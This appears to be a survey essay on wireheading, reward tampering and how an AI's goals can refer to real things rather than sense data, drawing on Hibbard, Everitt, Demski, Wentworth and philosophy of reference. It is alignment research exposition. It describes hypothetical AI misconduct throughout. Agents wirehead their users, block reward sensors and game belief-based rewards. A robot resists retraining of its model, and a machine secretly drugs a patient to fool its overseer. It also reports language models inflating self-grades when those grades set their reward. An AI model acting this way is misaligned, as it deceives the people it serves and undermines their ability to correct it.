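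An agent may also wirehead its users, such as by operating on their brains so that they rate their lives more highly. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard tries to prevent this by having the agent consult a model of each person as they were at a fixed earlier time. Each modelled person explores a simulation of a possible future and rates it between 0 and 1, and the agent averages the ratings. The ratings of a future in which surgery has made everyone easy to please therefore come from models of people who have not had the surgery.

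### Specifications and mistakes

Designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can't refer to the model's variables directly. Hibbard proposes writing a specification, in words, pictures or any other form, and having the agent find what matches it in the learned model. His example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. If the model contains nothing that fits the specification, or several things that do, the agent fails or keeps learning in the hope of finding a match. Everitt and Hutter add that if the model is a neural network, its designers may be unable to tell what its internal states represent.

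Hibbard concedes that his method can't work if the designers know nothing about the environment, but he points out that they would then be equally unable to write a good function of the agent's observations. For agents in the physical world, he expects designers to know enough. (How a specification can reliably pick out one thing in the world is a question in its own right.)

The agent's model can also be wrong. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler and more serious problems than wireheading. He gives the example of mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

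This is a good reply for errors that occur at random, but an agent has a reason to exploit some errors. Suppose a robot's model doesn't distinguish strawberries from wax copies, and the copies are nearer. The robot will deliver wax every time, because it picks the plan its model rates most highly, which favors plans that the model overrates. The robot won't notice anything wrong, and its designers might not either.

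Hibbard also says that he avoids becoming a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that he would then stop caring about his health and his wife. As with Tomasik's clever agent, this prediction deters him only if he judges that future by his present values.

### Tampering with the reward function's inputs

Everitt and colleagues treat the delusion box as tampering with the inputs to a reward function. The function itself may be sound, but the agent arranges for it to receive false information. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

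A reward function relies on some relationship between the agent's observations and the facts that matter for the task. Designers expect this relationship to vary a little, for instance when a robot turns its head, so not every change to the inputs is tampering. The agent tampers when it pushes the relationship outside the intended range. Taping a picture to the lens counts as tampering, even though the camera still accurately shows whatever is in front of it.

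If the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent has some reason to keep the view clear, because it needs the information too. If they have separate cameras, the agent can block the reward function's camera without losing its own view. A language model that grades its own work can be in a similar position. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reports that models inflated their grades when the grades determined their reward. The self-evaluation process was the same in every condition, which suggests that control over the reward was a cause of the inflation.

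Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies, which they illustrate with the grid world where an agent can cover its view with fake diamonds. A *history-based* reward function takes the whole history as its input, including the agent's actions, instead of only the latest observation. A *belief-based* reward function takes the agent's belief state, as Hibbard proposed. Their conclusions are as follows:

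| Agent | Conclusion | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward for its observations | It may have a reason to tamper with the inputs | |
| Has a history-based reward function | Some such function avoids the problem | Some deterministic policy reliably does the task |
| Has a belief-based reward function and plans for changes to its predictive model | It may have a reason to preserve the model | The reward function is fixed, and the model is private |
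| Has a belief-based reward function and ignores such changes | It has no reason to influence the model | The reward function is fixed, and the model is private |

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The agent uses its *predictive model* to form beliefs and predict observations. The model is *private* if it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if people can read the agent's beliefs and react to them, because the agent might then benefit from changing its beliefs to influence their reactions. Everitt and colleagues reach these conclusions with diagrams of what can cause what. Such a diagram can prove that an agent lacks a certain incentive but not that it has one, which is why two of the conclusions are worded with "may".

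The argument for history-based rewards is that the history records every action, so the reward function can give reward only as long as the agent has followed a policy that does the task. In the grid world, it could give reward only if the agent steps up, then steps right, and then stops. These moves put the diamond in the goal area without taking the agent to the tile that supplies fakes. But designers who already knew the right moves could program them directly and would not need a reward function. A useful reward function would detect success however the agent achieved it, and the argument doesn't show how to write one.

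Belief-based rewards work in the grid world because of two convenient features. The agent's view is clear at the start, and if it tries to add a fifth fake diamond, all the fakes disappear. To predict what it will see once they disappear, the agent has to remember where the real diamonds are. It therefore has reason to distinguish real diamonds from fakes in its belief state, and a reward function defined on that state can reward only the real ones.

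### Freezing a belief, or gaming it

A belief-based reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs, and different models may encode the same belief differently. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90 percent confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might represent this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the strawberry robot's reward is the first number, and retraining reverses the order, the robot will earn its highest reward when it is sure the pedestal is empty.

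An agent that foresees this has a reason to prevent the retraining, or at least to make sure that its reward function changes to match. If it prevents the retraining, it keeps all the mistakes in its old model. Hibbard describes a similar conflict in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. The agent should improve its model, and with it the utility function, as it gains experience, but it may calculate that removing these updates would better serve its current utility function. One of his proposals is to split the work between two agents. The first learns a model but never acts, and the second acts on that model. The designers can then decide how much the first agent should learn before the second starts.

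Agents that ignore future changes to their predictive model have no reason to block retraining, but they may still *game* the reward function. If the function mistakenly gives a high reward for some belief state, the agent can reach that state by changing the world, without deceiving itself. For example, suppose the reward function treats a robot's belief that there is a "red object on the pedestal" as meaning that a strawberry is there. The robot can put a red ball on the pedestal and correctly believe that a red object is there. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent with no incentive to alter its model at least keeps a stable relationship between the world and its beliefs, so people can in principle learn to interpret those beliefs.

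Recent work on language models shows what can happen when training can change the beliefs that earn the reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that train a model without giving it correct answers, rewarding it instead for being confident or for giving the same answer as most of its other attempts. These methods all strengthen whatever the model was already inclined to answer. This helps when its confident answers tend to be right, but otherwise makes it more sure of its mistakes. Performance rose and then collapsed, and the methods differed only in how soon. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) describes the same rise and collapse when training directly maximised a model's certainty, but found that training was stable when certainty was used only to weight the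 model's answers relative to one another.

These experiments don't test Hibbard's proposal. His formula rewards a state of affairs in proportion to its probability, while these methods reward certainty about anything and let training alter the model's confidence without new evidence. But the experiments do show that the assumption of a fixed predictive model matters. If training could directly raise the strawberry robot's confidence, the robot might become certain that a strawberry was there without fetching one, and a belief-based reward function would give it full reward.

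### What is left of the contrast?

A belief state is a summary of the history, so it can't contain more information than the history. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a history-based reward function can capture any task that a belief-based one can. The belief state is just more convenient, because it condenses a long history into a form the agent already uses to plan. Hibbard's u(h) is also, by definition, a function of the history.

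The forum post *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* objects that AIXI can't optimise parts of the world it doesn't observe. A draft of the post adds that a utility function over histories doesn't really solve this, because it still depends only on what the agent can see. Wyeth and Hutter say that their extension of AIXI to such functions covers several earlier alternatives to reward, including one of Hibbard's. So the robot whose goal is a strawberry image and the robot that maximises u\* both belong to the same formal family.

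But the two robots still behave differently, because one treats the image as success and the other treats it as evidence about the world. To prevent self-deception, a utility function therefore has to use the history, including the agent's own actions, to estimate the state of the world. It can do this without depending on anything outside the history.

A second difference appears when someone offers the agent a better model. Suppose the robot has put a wax strawberry on the pedestal, and its model, which has no notion of wax fruit, gives a probability of 0.95 that the task is done. Engineers offer it a new model that would put the probability at 0.02. If the robot's goal is to maximize the value that the *old* model computes from its history, the wax strawberry counts as a success and the robot has no use for the new model. If its goal is to have a real strawberry on the pedestal, and the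 old model was only its best means of judging that, it has a reason to take the engineers seriously and fetch real fruit. Before the offer, robots with these two goals might have made all the same choices. The difference would vanish if the old model had allowed for wax fruit, since the robot could then have learned about it from ordinary evidence, but designers cannot anticipate every possibility that a model might need to include.

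The equivalence can also fail for results that the agent will never observe. Suppose the robot packs strawberries into parcels and never hears whether they arrive intact. Hibbard's formula can handle this because the probability that a strawberry survives the journey depends on how carefully the robot packed it, and the history includes the packing. A trained agent may do worse. Everitt and colleagues observe that a model trained to predict observations need not represent progress that no possible observation could reveal. The robot might then have no beliefs about the fruit after it leaves the building, and the reward function would have nothing to evaluate. If some customers wrote back, the condition of the fruit would affect what the robot later observed, so keeping track of it would improve the model's predictions.

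## How can a goal refer to something the agent knows only through its senses?

Hibbard's agent has to find something in its model of the world that fits its designers' specification. If the strawberry robot's specification is a set of labelled examples, they have to lead the robot to the fruit rather than to its image or label, which nearly always accompany it. *Grounding* is whatever makes a goal or concept refer to a particular thing in the world. It is hard to provide for a machine because everything its designers show it arrives as sense data.

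### Pointing at a strawberry

Arbital describes a training session in which one person puts objects on a pedestal in front of a robot's camera, and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry there. Each press is the last step in a causal chain in which a farm grows a strawberry, someone puts it on the pedestal, and the viewer sees it, takes it for a strawberry and presses the button. The trainers want the robot to learn a concept from the middle of this chain, but they can indicate it only through the press at the end.

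Concepts about every link in the chain fit the labels equally well if nobody makes a mistake, but the later links fit better when people do. Suppose that in one of 1,000 examples a plastic strawberry fools the viewer, and in another the viewer slips on a banana peel and presses the button for a scarf (the banana peel and the scarf come from Arbital).

| Concept | Labels it gets right | What else would satisfy it |
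|---|---|---|
| It comes from a strawberry farm | 998 | A strawberry leaf |
| It is a strawberry | 998 | Nothing |
| The viewer thinks it is a strawberry | 999 | A plastic strawberry |
| Something presses the button | 1,000 | A small robot that presses the button |

A learner that aims only at accuracy and understands enough about the world will therefore adopt the button as its concept. An ordinary learner would probably treat two odd labels in a thousand as noise and keep the simpler concept. But the trainers can't count on this, because a system may learn about strawberries first and about the viewer's psychology much later. It would then behave well throughout its early tests and could learn the more accurate concept only once it was highly capable.

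The robot can't resolve the ambiguity by experiment either. If it presses the button to test whether its goal is a strawberry or a button press, a positive label appears, which supports the wrong answer. Arbital suggests that the machine should describe the possible goals to people and ask which one they meant. Another suggestion is a conservative machine that sticks closely to the examples, for instance by buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. Designers could also forbid any concept that involves the viewer, but the machine may then learn an equivalent concept, in the form of a very complicated property of the object that amounts to "fools the viewer". According to Arbital, machine learning might still cope with this, perhaps by capping the complexity of the strawberry concept once it is good enough.

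Yudkowsky proposes a test for a simpler version of the problem, which involves only the fruit and its image. To pass, an algorithm must:

- have a causal model of its environment;
- be able to learn concepts about any level of that model, including its own sense data;
- be able to learn a goal concept and pursue it;
- be capable of fooling its own senses or making fake objects;
- pursue the real thing anyway.

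The fourth condition matters because a robot can't show that it prefers the fruit to a picture of it unless it has a picture to hold up. Hibbard's three-variable example has a learned model and a way to falsify observations, but he wrote the utility function himself, so the agent never had to learn a goal from examples. An algorithm could also pass the test and still treat plastic strawberries as meeting the goal. For the fuller problem, Arbital recommends a simulated viewer who makes regular mistakes and a button the machine can reach, with new ways to manipulate the button appearing only after training.

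### Three ways to teach bridge-building

Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* compares three ways of teaching a machine to build bridges from examples.

The obvious way to give a machine the goal of building a bridge is to train a classifier, a program that sorts camera images into successful bridge-building and everything else, and have the machine seek images that the classifier accepts. Such a machine can satisfy the classifier by showing its camera a video of a bridge being built. Its trainers can film someone putting a television in front of the camera and label the footage a failure, but they can't think of every trick in advance. The classifier also stays the same while the rest of the machine keeps learning, so the machine may find tricks that nobody could have filmed.

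In the second method, the machine first learns a model of the world just by trying to predict well. The classifier then takes the state of this model as its input instead of the image. A new trick, such as showing the machine a bridge on a television, should fail because the model represents a television and no bridge. If the model later changes, the trainers can refit the classifier to the original examples.

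This method has a flaw that better data can't fix. Let L be the set of situations that people recorded for this machine and labelled as bridges. The concept "belongs to L" fits every training label by definition, so "is a bridge" can at best fit equally well, and it fits worse if people made any labelling mistakes. Trainers dealt with the television by adding a counterexample, but any example they add here enters the training set with its label, so "belongs to L" fits it too and can't be ruled out this way. The machine might prefer "is a bridge" because it is simpler, but that depends on how its model represents bridges and people, and a machine that knows a lot about its own training may be able to describe L quite simply.

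One commenter on the post asked if this was like overfitting, where a machine that learns the piano in a green room concludes that playing the piano means playing it in a green room. The comparison is only partly helpful, because trainers can move the piano to a blue room, but every example they show the machine will still be a training example. The same commenter observed that sense data are physical events too, so a classifier on the model's state might still pick out what happens in the camera. Everitt and Hutter raised the same problem about sensors, but here the designers don't write the utility function, so they can't use it to exclude the sensors.

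Another commenter found the result frustrating. The machine has a good model of the world, and people point to some things and ask for more like them, but the machine learns the category of things that cause people to point. It could then produce stimuli that manipulate people into pointing. The commenter hoped that a better understanding of reference might fix the method. Demski replied that he shared the intuition that the method should work, but that fixing it seemed to require changing how people give feedback.

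His third method makes such a change. People judge the machine's *hypotheses* about what a bridge is, for example by classifying imaginary cases. In one case, a bridge crosses a river and nobody has ever recorded or labelled it. In another, people have recorded a heap of rubble and labelled it a bridge. Anyone who understands the question will accept the unlabelled bridge and reject the rubble, which eliminates the hypothesis "belongs to L". Demski compares this to approval-directed agents, which also give people more of the work.

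The machine would have to explain its hypotheses in terms people can understand, which Demski admits is a large problem. Another difficulty is that the answers about imaginary worlds are also labels, and the concept "whatever people accept when someone describes it to them" fits them all. This concept is better than "belongs to L", since people usually judge a thing correctly when they hear an accurate description of it. But a machine that pursued it could still choose a bridge with a defect that the description would not reveal.

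A 2025 forum post, *Half-baked idea*, proposes a way to infer the causes of images without labels. Suppose a machine watches a room full of animals through a camera. The animals on the screen move continuously and have certain speeds and sizes. The machine looks for the model that contains the most objects with these properties, subject to some limit on the model's complexity. A model of the world contains more of them than a model of the pixels alone, because it includes similar objects that the camera never captures, so the machine chooses the model of the world. The post suggests that this works because people mostly care about things they can handle in ordinary life, and such things behave in simple ways.

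One commenter objected that the machine might find the right properties in atoms, cells or quantum fields, and that the method leaves too much work to whoever specifies the properties. The post's author replied that the aim was only a model that people could read, in which real strawberries and pictures of them would be easy to tell apart. People would then pick out the real ones. The post doesn't supply the limit on complexity, and without one a model can contain any number of objects of any kind.

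### When the machine's model has no such variable

So far we have assumed that the machine's model contains a strawberry or a bridge to point at. *The Pointers Problem*, a 2020 forum post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, drops this assumption. It argues that human values are functions of *latent variables*, which are quantities in people's models of the world that they infer but never observe directly. We care about trees and other people rather than the light that reaches our eyes, and we care about their true state rather than our estimate of it. If you paid someone to engrave your name on a spacecraft leaving the solar system, you would want the name to be there, even though you might never find out.

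A machine that tries to learn our values from our judgements is likely to learn what looks good to us, rather than what we value. In one of Wentworth's examples, a machine asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures. People rank a world low if its pictures include news reports of mass graves, but they don't notice massacres that no picture shows, so the machine concludes that people want massacres kept out of the news.

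Telling the machine to aim at the true values of the variables can fail, because a variable in someone's head may not match anything in the machine's model, or anything at all. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) uses the example of depression, which many psychologists regard as a set of problems that reinforce one another rather than a single hidden condition.

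We can put numbers on this. Suppose that Ann thinks of depression as one hidden condition, which half of a clinic's patients have. In her model, poor sleep, low energy and low mood each affect 90 percent of people with the condition and 10 percent of people without it. When she meets a patient with all three symptoms, her probability that he is depressed is

0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.1³) = 0.999

If he had only one of the three, it would be

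(0.9 × 0.1²) / (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9²) = 0.1

Ann's machine has a more accurate model, with no variable for depression. In this model poor sleep drains the patient's energy, low energy spoils his mood, and low mood keeps him awake. Two months of good sleep would break the circle. Ann asks the machine to cure his depression, and it could interpret this in several ways:

| What the machine aims at | What it does |
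|---|---|
| A low estimate by Ann | It secretly gives the patient drugs that hide two symptoms, and Ann's estimate falls from 0.999 to 0.1 |
| The variable in Ann's model | It ignores his sleep, because in her model symptoms are effects of depression and treating them can't cure it |
| Something in its own model | It has to decide whether "cured" means a broken circle, or just no symptoms today |

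The first interpretation is a way of wireheading Ann, and the second makes no use of what the machine knows. The third is what she needs, but her request doesn't specify how to translate "depression". A pill that suppresses all three symptoms for a day might count as a cure under one translation but not under another.

Demski reports that Wentworth favours finding the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski has doubts because there may be no good translation, in which case the machine should fail gracefully instead of using the least bad one. He suggests taking Ann's point of view. She can believe that someone else tracks depression better than she does, such as a psychiatrist with a Nobel Prize for a new theory of it. The machine should use a model whose estimates, *in Ann's judgement*, track the truth about depression. It is not enough for them to agree with her own estimates,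 since the machine could achieve that by fooling her. This allows the machine to know more than Ann and still serve her goal. However, it makes her trust in the machine important, and a clever machine could influence that too.

A good model of the world isn't always enough. Demski imagines people whose whole morality rests on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors. If they learn that there are no ghosts, they might still believe in honesty and family and stop using ghosts to explain why. They might give up everything they had justified by ghosts but still value dancing and physical pleasure. Or they might try to work out which of their values they would have held anyway. A machine could know all the facts about ghosts and still not know which of these reactions to serve, and the people themselves may not trust their first reaction.

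### Carrying a goal into a new model

The same difficulty can arise inside a single agent. In this literature, an agent's *ontology* is the set of things and states its model contains. If the agent replaces its model, a goal stated in terms of the old ontology may no longer make sense. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an *ontological crisis*. His example is an agent that wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects.

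An agent whose goal concerns only its percepts never faces this crisis, because it can change its model without changing the list of things it might perceive. De Blanc rejected this solution because people build agents to change the environment. He argued that a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and that the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

His own approach is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one, then apply the old utility function. He tried it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

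De Blanc's program looks for a translation φ from new squares to old ones, and another from old to new, that make the two models agree as closely as possible. They should predict the same observations, and a step in one model should match the same step in the other. The program starts from random translations and improves them little by little. The best result of ten runs appears in the first two columns below. The value of a new square s is then

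U(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U(t)

where the sum runs over the old squares t. The last column applies the formula to a second goal, standing on the third old square.

| New square | Old square it translates to | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

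With the original goal, the agent walks to the new right end, as most people would expect. With the second goal, it prefers the square next to the right end and gives the middle square about half credit.

The translation is far from perfect. Suppose the agent is on new square 2 and steps right, which takes it to new square 3. To predict this through the old model, we translate new square 2 to old square 2, step right to old square 3, and translate back. This gives new square 4 a probability of about 0.72 and new square 3, the correct square, only 0.28. The error doesn't affect the original goal, because the right end looks different from everywhere else and the program matches it exactly.

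Goals without such a landmark are more worrying. The earlier robot's old model had no notion of wax fruit. In the new model, a strawberry and a wax copy are different states, but both produce the image that the old model predicted for a strawberry. De Blanc's criterion would match both to the old "strawberry" state and give both a value of 1, because a translation that preserves the old model's structure also preserves its failure to distinguish them. The robot would go on delivering wax, even though it now knew that it was wax.

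De Blanc called his method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. A reviewer of Wentworth's post suggested an alternative in which the agent starts with a deliberately vague model that it never gives up. This model might include strawberries but leave much of their behavior unspecified. Every detailed hypothesis the agent considers, whether about cells or about atoms, must come with a map that shows which of its states count as strawberries. The agent can then apply its goal whatever it learns. The reviewer acknowledges that two hypotheses may fit all possible observations equally well. If they differ on whether wax counts as a strawberry, the agent has to choose between them based on its starting assumptions.

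In these proposals, the agent first learns a model and then attaches a goal to it. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* suggests that the goal might also influence which states the agent represents, including when it infers a new hidden cause. A robot that cares about fruit would then have a reason to distinguish fruit from wax, even if the distinction hardly improved its predictions. But a robot that only wanted to satisfy its customers might never draw the distinction.

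### What makes a thought about strawberries?

People know strawberries only through their senses too, yet we seem to have no trouble thinking about them. Philosophers have long tried to explain how. In *Brains in a vat*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagines an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Most people would deny that the ant has drawn Churchill, because it has never seen him, so resemblance is not enough for reference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* states Putnam's requirement as a "causal constraint", under which a word can refer to a thing only if the right kind of causal link connects them.

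In his best-known thought experiment, Putnam described a planet called Twin Earth. It is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. A person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth may be alike inside, but when they say "water" they refer to different liquids. *Externalism* is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and history.

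Putnam also used the causal constraint against the sceptical idea that we might be brains in vats, with a computer supplying all our experiences. A brain that has always been in a vat has had no contact with real vats, so its word "vat" can't refer to them. When it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its thought is not true. Kallestrup (2016) argues that the best version of this proof needs only the causal constraint, which some opponents of externalism also accept, and not a full causal theory of reference.

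Suppose engineers train the strawberry robot entirely in a simulator, where the strawberries are made of data. If Putnam is right, the robot's strawberry concept doesn't refer to fruit. At most it refers to something in the simulator, so a simulated strawberry would satisfy the robot's goal without deceiving it. (This could still be a goal about the world, if virtual objects are real.) A robot trained on photographs of actual strawberries would be in a better position to refer to fruit, because fruit helped cause the photographs.

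But the robot's strawberry state has many causes, so a causal connection alone doesn't determine which one it refers to. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, distinguish two ways a causal theory can identify the wrong one. In the *distality problem*, the cause it identifies is too near, such as a state of the retina instead of a dog. This is another form of the pointing finger problem. In the *disjunction problem*, the cause is too broad, such as "a dog, or a fox at a distance". A theory that can't solve the disjunction problem implies that nobody ever mistakes a fox for a dog.

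Two simple theories show why it is difficult to avoid both. Suppose that a strawberry produces a strawberry image 95 percent of the time, that the image puts the robot into its strawberry state 98 percent of the time, and that the state never occurs without the image. One theory is that the state refers to whatever makes the state most probable:

P(state | image) = 0.98

P(state | strawberry) = 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.93

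On this theory the state refers to the image. The fruit can never win, because it affects the state only through the image. Another theory is that the state refers to whatever is most probable given the state. If nine in ten strawberry states come from strawberries and the rest from wax copies, then

P(strawberry | state) = 0.9

P(strawberry or wax | state) = 1

so the state refers to "strawberry or wax", and the robot is never wrong about wax. Roche and Sober examined eight basic theories that use only causes and probabilities, together with 240 combinations of them. Some could solve the distality problem and some the disjunction problem, but none could solve both.

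Fred Dretske counted only the probabilities during training, so that a fox encountered later could cause a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Jerry Fodor introduced his theory of "asymmetric dependency" to deal with disjunctions. On this theory, wax copies don't count, since they set off the strawberry state only because strawberries do, and not the other way round. But strawberries set it off only because strawberry images do, so the state again seems to refer to the image.

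### An externalist account of AI

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, argue for an externalist account of what AI systems represent. They compare searching a neural network for its meaning to studying a banknote's molecules to find out why it is valuable. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that rates loan applicants. It has no intentions and has never pointed at anything, but its programmers trained it on cases they labelled "high risk" or "low risk" and scored it by how well it matched the labels. Cappelen and Dever suggest that this training connects its outputs to the property of being high risk, much as a christening connects a name to a baby.

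Their account, like Arbital's, has to deal with bad labels. Suppose a programmer, Pat, wrongly labels three reliable borrowers as high risk. If SmartCredit represents whatever the labelled cases have in common, it represents the odd property of being high risk or one of those three people. If it represents what Pat *intended*, it represents high risk, and Pat simply gave it three false labels. The second version would also solve the problem of the scarf, because the viewer never meant to call a scarf a strawberry.

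Cappelen and Dever choose between such versions by asking which interpretation would give the system's users the most knowledge. They find that the answer can depend on the bank's lending policy, or on how many applicants speculate in bitcoin. This test may be reasonable for interpreting an output, but it is a strange way to determine an agent's goal, because the goal could change when the bank changed its policy, even though nothing in the agent had changed.

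Externalism makes world-directed goals fairly easy to have. A robot that trained on real strawberries, with trainers who meant strawberries, can have a goal that refers to strawberries even if all it ever received was pixels. But this kind of reference gives designers little control over what the robot does. Two robots could have identical programs, but one trained on strawberries and the other in a town where the only "strawberries" were wax and the trainers wanted wax. If we put both in a kitchen where a wax copy is nearer than the fruit, and neither robot can tell them apart, both will fetch the wax. On the externalist view, the second robot has succeeded and the first has made a mistake.

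Both robots act on some internal test that fruit and wax both pass. Cappelen and Dever describe a similar gap in a program that detects stop signs. During training, the program comes to rely on some structural property of photographs that stop signs happened to have. A few pieces of coloured tape on a sign can remove that property, though they would hardly trouble a human driver. Cappelen and Dever use the case to question whether we could do without meaning and just treat the program as a reliable instrument. For designers, it is also a warning that a system can refer to the right thing and still behave wrongly.

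The gap can widen if the system keeps learning. Cappelen and Dever imagine a bank that trains a program to detect loans that borrowers won't repay. The programmer then changes the feedback to reflect how much money each mistake costs, and later to reflect the bank's overall health. Profits rise, but nobody knows any longer which features of an application the program responds to. The answer "loans that are good for the bank" would not help much. A human adviser who gave that answer would be telling us why he looks for a certain feature, but not what the feature is. If the program can also revise its own scoring, even the reason may become unclear.

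*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) discusses Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen's argument that a language model's words can refer even though the model has access only to text. The paper accepts their externalist premise but doubts that words refer regardless of the speaker's intentions. Saul Kripke, whose theory of names Cappelen and Dever adapt, held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to my pet aardvark, I am not referring to the emperor.

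A designer would want a robot to meet Kripke's condition. Suppose the first robot treats its internal test as a fallible guide to what its trainers meant by "strawberry". When it learns that wax passes the test, it has a reason to change the test and go back for the fruit. A robot without this kind of deference may refer to strawberries just as well, but it has no reason to correct itself. This deference also needs grounding, because the robot knows what its trainers meant only through its senses.

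### Referring to strawberries without pursuing them

Being able to refer to something perfectly would not make a machine pursue it. A robot whose goal is to get the button pressed has an excellent reason to understand strawberries, because the viewer presses the button for them. Similarly, an alien could understand human happiness as well as we do and not care about it at all.

This distinction has become more important as AI systems have improved. Language models can now explain the difference between a strawberry and a picture of one, and they usually understand an ordinary request as the speaker meant it. A capable system will therefore probably have some internal variable that corresponds closely to our concept, and Wentworth's problem is less severe for strawberries than for ghosts. Designers still have to find or otherwise describe that variable and make the system's choices depend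 on it. An instruction in English does this only if the system already aims to do what people mean.

Externalism makes it harder to read a system's beliefs and goals from its internal workings. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that these workings alone won't determine what the system's attitudes are about if that depends on its environment. One of his remedies is to look only for *narrow content*, the part of a thought's content that depends just on the system's internal states. The two robots in the kitchen share their narrow content because their programs are identical. Narrow content is the more useful part for predicting which object a robot will fetch, but it would not show which of the robots had made a mistake.

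To tell a mistaken belief from an unwanted goal, researchers need evidence about both. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore assesses agents' behaviour against their internal beliefs as well as the facts. It notes that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, such as that the agent can observe everything and generalises perfectly to new environments. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a pizza drone with a mislabelled map, and calls for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough for researchers to measure both in an AI system.

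Suppose a robot has just delivered a wax strawberry, and we show it how to tell wax from fruit. It will go back for a real strawberry if that is what it wanted all along, but it will stay where it is if it wanted something that passed its old test. A robot that wants us to press the button will also go back, at least while we are there to check the fruit.

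## What is the case for goals about perceptions?

To give the strawberry robot a goal about fruit, a designer has to define "fruit" in a way that still holds whatever the robot later learns. Goals about perceptions avoid most of this work. Some neuroscientists also think every living thing already has such goals, and some AI safety researchers think a machine whose only goal is a high score would be less dangerous than one with goals about the world.

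### Goals without a model of the world

A designer can specify a goal about observations using only a list of the observations the agent can receive and the actions it can take. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) defines goals this way, as a ranking of possible histories of observations and actions, or of lotteries between those histories. The environment limits which histories the agent can bring about, but it isn't needed to define the goal. De Blanc observed that such a goal also still applies after any change in the agent's model.

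The *reward hypothesis* comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. In 2021 David Silver and colleagues proposed a related hypothesis, "reward is enough", on which intelligence and all its abilities serve to maximise reward. Bowling and colleagues ask what a ranking of histories must be like for Sutton's hypothesis to hold, and they find five conditions:

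- *Completeness*: the goal ranks any two lotteries, or treats them as equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two lotteries doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1.

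The first four are standard in decision theory, where they guarantee that some utility function represents the ranking. We could then call each step's rise in utility its reward, but calculating this might take a memory of the entire history. The fifth condition removes the need for memory. Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking meets all five exactly when the utility of a history that starts with step t and continues as h is

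u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where the reward r(t) depends only on the observation and action at that step.

None of these conditions requires the agent to want reward. They concern the ranking, which r describes. An agent's choices can fit a reward function without the agent caring about any signal, just as a person's choices can fit a utility function without the person craving utility. Bowling and colleagues also cover the case where the ranking belongs to a designer, who watches the agent and sends it rewards. In that case, their theorem shows when a stream of numbers can express what the designer wants, but not what the agent will come to want or whether it will interfere with the sending of rewards.

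The fifth condition also rules out the strawberry robot's goal if the robot judges its success from its whole history, as u\* does. Let t be the step in which the robot raises the picture. Whether the next image shows a strawberry then makes no difference, so γ(t) has to be 0. But if the robot lowers the picture and looks again, a strawberry image is worth as much as before, so γ(t) has to be 1. No single value of γ(t) fits both cases, so no reward based only on the latest image and action can express this goal.

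The designer can fix this by making the reward depend on a record of whether the picture is up. Bowling and colleagues suggest enlarging the state in this way for a similar violation. But the designer must then know about pictures, television screens and anything else that could fool the camera. Goals that are easy to define without knowing anything about the environment tend to be those that can be met by showing the camera a picture, so the argument from definability is weakest for the tasks designers care most about.

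Some goals fail the conditions for reasons unrelated to deception. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that no reward of this memoryless kind can express certain tasks, although an efficient algorithm can detect which tasks these are. For example, a robot might have to use one gripper in the kitchen and the other in the pantry, with either arrangement acceptable. Rewarding each gripper in each room separately can't capture this, because the right choice in one room depends on the choice in the other.

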